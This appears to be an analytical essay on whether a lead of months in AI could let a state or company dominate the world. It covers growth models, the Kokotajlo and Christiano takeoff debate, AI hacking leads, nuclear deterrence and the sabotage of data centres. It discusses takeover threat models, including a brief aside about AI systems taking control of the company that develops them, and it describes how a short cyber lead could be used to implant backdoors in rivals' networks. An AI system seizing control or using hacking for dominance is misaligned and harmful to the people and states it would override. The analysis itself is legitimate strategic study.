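In Sytsma's model, a lead grows only if the leader has a feedback that is stronger than copying. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) derives a growing lead from a simpler assumption, that growth speeds up. Today an economy can't produce more workers just by investing more. If AI and robots could do all the work, investment would produce more workers, and those workers would produce still more. Davidson expects each doubling of output to come sooner than the last, though most economists expect no large acceleration.

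Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, so the smaller one is about 14 years behind. If both then follow the same accelerating path, the smaller one stays 14 years behind. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lag amounts to seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller one. Similarly, in the software feedback loop, a follower stays six months behind but falls further behind in capability.

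Trade complicates the argument because the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must produce more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI could come to produce most of the world's output, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If America's output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be over 70%. The precedent is weak, because Britain went from 1% to 8%, which is much easier than going from a quarter to a majority, and it took four centuries. The United States and its allies could reach a majority sooner, but only a narrow one. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European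 Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority even if only Canada stayed out.

Once such a bloc, made up of 51% of the world, had outgrown the other 49%, a majority within it could do the same to its partners. Countries that foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away.

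The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, who have the factories and the skilled workers. Those manufacturers would then build the new robots in Germany, where engineers could study them and the government could tax the profits. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks one country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort of this kind. A group that had seized power might do that, and so might a bloc of democracies that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind.

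Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He argued that even if AI was inventing new products 100 times as fast as before, people would still take months or years to work out how each one was made, and it would be obsolete by the time they had copied it. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as invention. They came closer to agreeing once it was clear that Kokotajlo had in mind followers whose AI was much worse than the leader's. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead might then make copying too slow, but he expected followers to get equally good AI once the software feedback loop slowed down. He thought they would still have time to catch up if building the new industries took years.

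The outcome therefore depends on how fast factories and robots can multiply while the leader is ahead. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output has six months in which it alone can grow at the new speed. To overtake everyone else combined, it would have to triple its output, which means doubling it about every four months. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AI became able to do all human work. At that rate, the country would end the six months with about a third of the world's output. Davidson later thought faster doubling was more plausible, because the software feedback loop might already have produced much better AI by then. Even so, a six-month lead would be enough only if industry grew at an unprecedented speed.

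A company would have to grow faster still. In Davidson's example, it starts with $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company has nine months before others match its AI, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson thinks this is unlikely but not impossible, and adds that the government would have strong reasons to step in.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim something that others could not take back. Davidson's example is space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of the world's output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them after its technological lead ended. It might claim more than 90% if whoever arrives first can shut out the rest, but Davidson leaves open whether they can.

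Neither Davidson nor Sytsma shows that a country with a much larger economy can dominate other countries. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Both have nuclear weapons, and the United States can't impose its will on either. Davidson answered that a country so far ahead would probably also develop the technology to disarm nuclear-armed rivals.

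## Whether a temporary lead is enough to overpower rivals

A lead of only months could still decide who rules the world if the leader could do enough in that time. The best-known argument for this is by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later found a serious mistake in it. Under the corrected argument, a large state that does much of its own research still has some chance of gaining a decisive advantage, but a company has much less. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 and one AI model's lead in hacking ability in 2026 come close to testing this, but nobody used either lead to overpower everyone else.

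### Thirty years of progress in a few months

Kokotajlo posted his argument in 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and the research group AI Impacts also published it. He was responding to people who expected AI to spread as the technology of the Industrial Revolution did, with many countries and companies improving it gradually and none getting far ahead. He accepted that picture, along with Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

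His first premise is that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country of the day could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. To compare countries across time he borrows Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

On the Elo scale, a side rated 400 points above its opponent has a 91% chance of winning. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also than the entire world of 1910. As evidence, he notes that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860 and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. He also argues that any great power of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not opposed it.

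The second premise is that the lead a country needs shrinks in proportion to how much progress speeds up. If technology advances ten times as fast, a three-year lead gives the same advantage that a 30-year lead did before.

| Pace compared with the Industrial Revolution | Lead worth 30 years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years |
| 30 times | 1 year |
| 50 times | 7 months |
| 100 times | 3.6 months |

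The third premise is that a leader can keep such a lead by hoarding what it discovers. Every project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the leader only needs more secrets than any single rival has and doesn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to become only slightly more common, because people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments, and spies would still need time to rise through them. He also thinks a leader could rely on investors' money for about five years without selling its discoveries, as DeepMind relied on its parent company's money.

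England tried to protect its technological lead early in the Industrial Revolution by passing laws to keep its new machinery from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and know-how past customs officials. Kokotajlo replies that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does.

In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut the lead to six months. He writes that those six months would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That estimate is too high, because at 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months equals only five to 50 years of progress. Six months would equal 30 years only if progress were 60 times as fast.

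Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. On this reasoning, that lead would be decisive only if progress were about 50 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace does not show that progress is that fast. The estimate also covers only one company's models, while the 30-year lead in Kokotajlo's examples covered ships, guns, factories and everything else a country fights with.

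### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo came back to the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He first improved it, so that it ran roughly as follows:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has been enough for a decisive strategic advantage, though for much of earlier history it was not.
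2. As progress speeds up, the necessary lead shrinks in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years.
3. Leads of that length are reasonably common today, and there could be one in AI.
4. The leader has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for the few years that matter.

He then gave up the fourth step. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, which shrinks automatically when everyone speeds up.

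Suppose the world publishes 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 more that it keeps secret. A follower with only the published ideas is three years behind. Now suppose AI makes everyone's research ten times as fast. The world then publishes 1,000 ideas a year, so the leader's 300 secrets put it less than four months ahead. To be three years ahead again, it needs 3,000 secrets. Measuring the lead in ideas instead of years doesn't change this, because 30 years of progress at the old pace also came to 3,000 ideas.

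How long the leader takes to collect the other 2,700 depends on how much of its progress is its own. If a tenth of its new ideas come from its own researchers and the rest from publications, it adds about 110 secrets a year and needs 24 years. If three-tenths are its own it needs a little over six years, and if half are, less than three. (All this assumes that nobody steals or rediscovers the secrets, and that having them doesn't make the leader's research faster.)

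Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If one sets off three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This happens when every project shares nothing, and it matches the software feedback loop. Published research is like a strong wind blowing on both cars from behind. It leaves the distance between them much the same but reduces the time between them.

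Kokotajlo initially thought that the factors lengthening a lead outweighed those shortening it. A leader attracts staff and investors, can lobby for rules that hold competitors back, and may gain more data as more people use its products. The factors he counted as shortening a lead were lost sales and spying. He later added the lead's automatic shrinkage to these, and thought the other factors would have to be very strong to overcome it.

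Kokotajlo told a reader of the review that his corrected reasoning led to nearly the opposite conclusion: the more widely AI progress is spread, the less likely anyone is to gain a decisive advantage. He still guessed that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain one. He also thought, with some hesitation, that a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in the past, because leaks would not speed up as much as research.

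A lead in compute is harder to copy than a lead in ideas, because rivals can read the leader's papers but can't use its chips. If *Secret Sauce* is right that training compute explains most of the progress at the frontier, much of the leader's progress comes from a resource it doesn't share. Rivals have chips too, though, so the leader keeps its lead in time only while its stock of chips grows as fast as theirs.

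### Trade, near-equal rivals and coalitions

Christiano's objections did not depend on this mistake. In the discussion of the 2019 post, he argued that a project that hoarded its inventions would lose to projects that traded. AI research needs chips, energy and data, and companies pay for these by selling what they make. If AI were already making the economy grow very fast, companies that sold their AI would soon be far richer than one that didn't, and the hoarder's investors might be unable to match their spending. Christiano added that if a project's inventions made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world just by selling its products. Kokotajlo doubted this, because such a company would attract too much attention, and governments would tax or nationalise it, or others would copy it.

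Kokotajlo defended hoarding by arguing that armed forces routinely keep their technology secret, and that investors would be willing to wait for a company that seemed a few years from human-level AI. His better argument concerned governments, which can tax a growing AI industry and put the money into a secret project, so that the project's budget grows with the industry. This answers the objection for a state but not for a company, and OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to sell access to most of their models while they raise money.

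In Christiano's view, as Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs it, the runners-up can fight back fairly effectively with AI that is almost as capable as the leader's. They soon reach the level the leader had when the fight began, even if the leader has moved on by then. The same page suggests that even Christiano would expect one actor to dominate if somebody dropped a single very advanced AI into an otherwise unchanged world. The two sides therefore disagree more about what everyone else would have when such an AI arrived than about how powerful it would be.

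The second to tenth strongest projects could also join forces, and together they could easily have more chips and researchers than the first. Kokotajlo pointed out that the second to tenth strongest countries could likewise unite against the strongest, but usually don't. He expected two or three alliances of about equal strength instead. He also thought a large coalition would struggle to keep its discoveries from the leader, because someone among its many people would leak or sell them, while the leader had only one organisation to guard. Christiano doubted that secrecy was worth that much. He argued that a coalition whose members traded freely would look much like today's world economy, and that a project that cut itself off from it would lose more than it gained.

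Two or three equal alliances would probably hinder anyone trying to dominate. A coalition can stop a leader larger than itself if it is strong enough that attacking it would do the leader too much harm.

Christiano also thought that AI progress came mostly from compute, energy and data, and much less from a few brilliant people talking to one another. Kokotajlo replied that this might help the front-runner, because if progress depended only on compute, the project with the most compute could pull ahead for as long as its money lasted. Christiano objected that a project with more compute than all the others combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, which made it more like a coalition of states. Kokotajlo had meant only a project with more compute than any other single project.

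The figures for the end of 2025 suggest that a government could pull well ahead of its rival, though OpenAI had not. OpenAI had 10% more compute than Google DeepMind, which was worth a lead of only about two weeks. A government that pooled its country's chips and had nine times as many as its rival would be almost 11 months ahead, and could tax its citizens to maintain that lead.

Christiano and Kokotajlo turned out to agree about states. Christiano thought it quite possible for a major power to pull ahead technologically and then win a war "handily", and he expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo had never imagined a company defeating the American army either. He wrote in the review that he was thinking of a company gaining control of the government through lobbying, activism and perhaps underhand methods, probably after AI systems had taken control of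 the company.

The 30-year figure is based on great powers. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a small actor would need a longer lead. Kokotajlo agreed, and thought that the Estonia of 2020 could probably have taken over the world of 1920, but he was much less sure about the world of 1970. If even a country needs a lead of well over 50 years, a company that is three months ahead of its rivals has no obvious way to rule them by force.

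### The German army of 1939 in the world of 1910

One objection to Kokotajlo's comparison of Germany in 1939 with the world of 1910 is that Germany would have run out of supplies. Germany went to war without the reserves of fuel and munitions it needed to conquer western Europe, and it imported essential goods from the Soviet Union until 1941. In 1910, the Russian Empire could not have sold it the same goods, and European industry could not have produced enough good steel and fuel for a modern army. German tanks would have broken through the defenders but then run out of fuel.

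Kokotajlo first replied that Germany would overrun western Europe before the German economy collapsed, or would need a year or two to reorganise and could then conquer the world. After hearing more about the missing fuel, he conceded that the objector might be right. If the objector was right, even a 29-year lead in weapons would not have been enough without the industry that kept them working.

According to the same critic, European armies before the First World War lived largely off the land and captured equipment. The colonial conquests are therefore a poor guide to what a leader in advanced technology could do today, because such a leader couldn't supply its machines with what it captured.

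An AI leader would face a similar difficulty in producing anything physical. Its AI might design a drone that beats every existing one, but it would have to build the drones in today's factories, with today's supplies of batteries, motors and explosives. If retooling the factories took a year and the lead lasted seven months, rivals would have equally good designs before the leader had a large fleet.

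The history of battleships suggests that a lead in AI models would be short. When a new type of ship made the old fleets obsolete, every country with suitable shipyards switched to it, and the race started again from nearly level positions. Having more shipyards gave a longer advantage than having a better design. Chips may play the same role in AI as shipyards did then, which is the best reason to think a lead in compute would matter more than a lead in models. But a country that owned most of the world's chips would still need ordinary factories to make weapons.

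Hacking is probably the most likely way for a lead of a few months to be decisive, if such a short lead can be decisive at all. An AI that can break into power stations or military networks needs only chips to run on and a connection to the target. It doesn't need new factories, because the machines it attacks already exist.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. According to AI Impacts, Kokotajlo cites this as evidence that a lead can survive espionage, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. The same period is also the hardest to reconcile with the view that a large technological lead brings domination, because the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin during those years.

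One explanation is that the United States lacked the capacity to defeat the Soviet Union. It had only about ten atomic bombs in 1946 and fewer than 200 in 1949, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in the middle of Europe. The Soviet Union had also kept fighting in the Second World War after losing much of its western territory and many millions of people, so a few dozen bombs might well not have forced it to surrender. Occupying it would have taken an army that the United States was then sending home.

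The other explanation is that the United States did not want to dominate the Soviet Union. It would have had to kill enormous numbers of people in a country that had recently been its ally, and the American public wanted peace. Kokotajlo stresses that whoever has a decisive strategic advantage may be too cautious or too ethical to use it, so on this explanation the United States could still have had one.

 

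The military capacity of the United States after 1945 depended partly on what it wanted to do. A government set on ruling the world would have built bombs and bombers much faster and kept its army together. The United States therefore probably had no decisive advantage in the first years of its nuclear monopoly, but it might have been able to build one before the monopoly ended in 1949 if it had tried.

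The four-year American lead in nuclear weapons was far too short by Kokotajlo's measure, which requires a lead of about 30 years at the pace of that era. The lead was also narrow. A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* distinguishes a broad advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in a single important capability. The bomb gave the United States a tall advantage, and a country needs the rest of its forces to make use of one.

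If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead equivalent to those four years would last between two weeks and five months. Kokotajlo expects spies to find such a short period hard to use, because human institutions don't speed up as much as technology. But the leader also relies on human institutions, and its officials would have to notice the advantage, trust it, agree on a plan and carry it out before rivals caught up. One participant in the 2019 discussion expected several AI systems to have such an opportunity at different times and not act on it, because none could be sure of success.

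### The hacking lead of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and link them into a complete break-in. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also describes the model as a step up.

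Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure the ability to build cyberattacks, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, was about three months ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview's lead over its nearest rival was closer to four months than seven.

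The first comparisons made the lead look even smaller. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded in early May that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

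Epoch AI gives two reasons why these comparisons misled people. Some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, and some tests were so easy that they barely distinguished the two models. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), the version that Glasswing members received completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten, which no other model had done.

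That larger lead was also brief, lasting about three months on the corporate network test. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Chinese developers took longer, and how much longer depends on the skill. In July, Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, was roughly level with Mythos at finding flaws. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and well below that of the strongest closed American models. The two findings are compatible because finding flaws is a different skill from exploiting them, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very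 good at finding flaws.

At the end of September, less than six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had hacking abilities in the same class (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic has some reason to make Chinese models sound dangerous, but no reason to understate its own lead. If the comparison is accurate, its lead over models that anyone can download lasted about half a year.

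Anthropic and its partners used the time for defence. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Epoch AI warns that much of this increase may reflect spending, since Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The maintainers of curl, which is very heavily checked, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers get equally capable ones without safeguards.

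A government with sole access could have used the same months to break into rivals' networks, copy their secrets (including the weights of their AI models) and leave hidden back doors. Some back doors would have outlasted the lead, since they keep working until somebody finds them. This is the most plausible way to turn a short lead into a longer advantage. But once the rivals had a comparable model, they could have used it to search their own systems for them.

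Such a campaign probably could not have overpowered a major state. The simulated networks had no defenders. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, May 2026) reported that early users still had to direct the models and check their results. The number of skilled people would therefore have limited the number of attacks, however many chips the attacker had. An attacker can't occupy territory by breaking into computers, and a rival with nuclear weapons could still have threatened to use them.

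A more capable successor might not need those people. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend. If the pace holds, a six-month lead will be worth more each year, though the leader's rivals will also have better tools to repair their software.

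## How rivals can stop a lead from becoming decisive

A state with the best AI still can't dominate a country that can destroy its cities. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leading state would have to disarm every nuclear-armed rival, or make their weapons useless, before those rivals caught up or interfered. A lead of six or 12 months is probably too short for that, and even 24 months looks too short unless AI also lets the leader build and deploy military hardware far faster than anyone can today.

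### What a disarming strike requires

Nuclear deterrence rests on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with devastating force. In a conversation with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to remove it. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles that remain.

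Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and the boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes to pick up traces that analysts miss. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attack that missed one submarine would probably fail.

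Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding these in satellite images, and the United States probably already has more images than its analysts can look at. But even without AI as good as the attacker's, the crews can hide the trucks under nets and bridges, move them at night or under cloud, and set out decoys.

Cutting a government off from its nuclear forces could be difficult. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Even if the government were cut off, its forces might still retaliate. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union designed a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

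Interceptors have less than 30 minutes to hit warheads that travel at 20 times the speed of sound. The warheads fly among decoys that cost much less than the interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

### Why 95% is not enough

Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and a first strike destroys 95% of them. The remaining ten are enough to devastate several large cities. If the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all 200 would be about one in 28,500. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

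Failures are unlikely to be independent, though. If the rival kept its warheads on ten submarines, with 20 on each, an attacker with a 95% chance of sinking each submarine would sink all ten about 60% of the time. An average of ten warheads would still survive, but any single attack would leave either none or at least 20. Missile defence would help the attacker, but not enough. If the rival fired ten surviving warheads and the interceptors had a 90% chance of stopping each, at least one would get through about 65% of the time.

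The attacker also can't measure these percentages in advance. It can practise following one submarine, but it can't rehearse the whole strike against the real targets. Testing malware on a rival's nuclear network could look like the start of a war, and a simulated network is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real one. Suppose an AI calculates a 99% chance of complete success, but there is a one in ten chance that decoys have fooled it and the strike would fail. The real chance of success is then about 89%, and a president would have no good way to check whether the chance of being fooled was one in ten or one in three.

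Better AI may also make decoys more convincing. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that helps countries deceive their enemies and so preserves deterrence.

Some strategists would still see great value in a strike that destroyed 95% of a rival's weapons. Winter-Levy says that American policy has long aimed to limit the damage an enemy could do, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader that could reduce retaliation from 200 warheads to ten might make more believable threats. This would give it more bargaining power, but it would not dominate its rival, because a government facing its own destruction could still use the ten.

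Nuclear weapons directly protect only the few countries that have them. A leader might be able to coerce many other countries, except those that a nuclear-armed ally would defend. But to dominate the whole world, it would have to overcome every nuclear power.

### What fast progress could change

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could create a period when deterrence fails. That depends on whether the leader turns better AI into military advantage faster than its rivals adapt. In a partial precedent, the American navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

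Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks such a window could open by the mid-2030s. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by automating design, testing and paperwork. Missile defence is unaffordable if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but if the interceptor costs only $100,000, the defender can afford to build more interceptors than the attacker builds missiles.

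But a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction that Pimpale predicts would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Even a tenfold reduction looks hard to reach by automating office work. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and development plus administration make up between half and 70% of spending. Removing all of those costs would make the product two to three times cheaper. To reach tenfold, the cost of manufacturing and launch would also have to fall by 70–80%. Some of that cost is white-collar labour too, but much of it is materials and physical work.

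The leader would also have to build a great deal of hardware:

| Aim | What better software could do | What else the leader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Combine data the leader already collects | Many radar and laser satellites, and underwater drones to follow the boats |
| Find mobile launchers | Pick them out of existing images | Frequent satellite coverage, and enough missiles to hit them all at once |
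| Disable command networks | Find flaws and write malware | Access to secret networks, and a realistic copy to practise on |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Track warheads and recognise decoys | Tens of thousands of interceptors, rockets to launch them, and tests |

The United States is planning radar satellites that might detect submarines' wakes, but the first will not launch until 2028, according to Pimpale. Radar detects wakes only under certain conditions, and lasers reach only about 200 metres below the surface, in clear weather. Both would reveal a submarine's position only now and then, so the leader would still need drones to track it. Rivals would see all this being built and could respond with more missiles, submarines and decoys, though Pimpale expects a rival with worse AI to pay more for each addition than the leader pays to counter it.

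Rivals would be less likely to notice if the leader got better at analysing images and signals it already has. Better analysis requires the least construction, so it is the most plausible way for a short lead to weaken deterrence. The leader would still need enough weapons ready to act on the analysis, and it would risk losing its cities if the untested analysis was wrong.

Economic scale is a slower route to a decisive advantage. A country that had outgrown its rivals could afford more satellites and interceptors, but the United States' wealth alone has not made North Korea obey it. Winter-Levy allows that new forms of power might bypass nuclear weapons, but points out that sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have a poor record of forcing nuclear-armed states to give way on things they care about.

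### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

A rival that doubts its nuclear deterrent will hold could try to stop the leader's AI project first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to meet any bid for dominance through AI with preventive sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The rival would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres, and finally to attacks on other targets. If each side expects this response, neither should bid for dominance.

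Unlike in nuclear deterrence, the rival would attack before the leader had used its weapon. The threat would work only if the rival could detect the leader's bid in advance, the leader's data centres were vulnerable, and the leader believed the rival would attack.

Rivals need to detect a bid for dominance before they can stop it. Satellites can easily spot large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials. A government could miss a new method in the same way. It could also see a rival buying chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and attack without cause.

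Hendrycks has suggested that nobody should cross the line of running thousands of AIs that do AI research without people. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that developers will approach this line gradually, so there may be no moment that clearly justifies an attack. OpenAI's experience supports the objection, since its agents' success rate on some research tasks doubled in seven months with no obvious point at which a rival should have acted. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, activities that are easier to monitor.

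In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that vague red lines can also deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. They also cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. That seems reasonable if it takes years, but a few months is not long for spies to notice, analysts to agree and a government to decide.

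Cheap weapons can put data centres out of action for a long time. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline, and that the company said it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones.

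But the strikes did not necessarily stop the customers' work. Customers had to move it to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect that an AI project would also move its work or rebuild. The Gulf sites were also within easy reach of Iran, while most of America's data centres are an ocean away from any likely attacker.

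If the leader has nine times as many chips as a follower, the follower would have to destroy eight-ninths of them to draw level. At 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, losing half its chips would set the leader back a little over three months. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Losing the same share of its chips would set the leader back a little over two weeks. A single company might lose a larger share, since much of its compute may sit in a few huge sites, but its government could lend it other companies' chips.

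Moving data centres underground would protect them from bombs, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering it. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects would be hard to put underground because of their size and the heat they produce, and that protecting them against all kinds of sabotage would slow the leader down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a far less stable situation.

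A rival's threat to sabotage the leader's data centres may not be credible, because the leader can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence therefore helps protect the leader's data centres, as well as helping to stop the leader from conquering its rival.

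The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter a leader who expects to win everything. The RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even if it doesn't deter, because the leader must devote resources to protection and each attack is a warning of worse to come.

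Covert cyber sabotage is the most believable part of the proposal. MIRI reports that in war games players often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects continue more slowly. Sabotage may not help the follower much, because the leader can sabotage the follower's project too. A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the proposal and counts stealing model weights as sabotage, since it narrows the gap. For a follower in a hurry, theft may well be the better choice, because it provides a working model and carries less risk of war than bombing.

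### Chip supplies, alliances and crash programmes

A rival could also stop the leader from getting new chips. TSMC makes most of the best ones in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block this supply chain for months or years.

A blockade would leave the leader with the chips it already has, so it would shrink the lead slowly. Suppose a leader with nine times the follower's compute gets no new chips, while the follower's stock triples every year. The lead falls to about five to one after six months and three to one after a year, and disappears after two years. But a blockade of Taiwan would also cut off most of the chips that China imports or smuggles. If China's own factories increased its stock by only 50% a year, the ratio would still be four to one after two years.

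The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could put pressure on the United States without a blockade, by refusing to sell it chipmaking equipment, chips or memory. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated AI research to alarm even US allies, because they would suffer too if the leader lost control of its AI. But these three countries depend on American protection, and their chip industries depend partly on American equipment. They would probably act against the United States only if they feared it more than they feared China.

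A broad alliance would narrow the gap in compute but not close it. By Epoch AI's count of where chips have ended up, if China could use every chip outside the United States, the American lead in compute would fall from about seven to one to 2.6 to one, and China's lag would fall from nine or ten months to less than five. A real alliance would have fewer chips, since many of those outside the United States belong to American companies or are in countries friendly to it. Allies could share models more easily than chips. A nuclear-armed state could also protect its partners by extending its deterrent to them.

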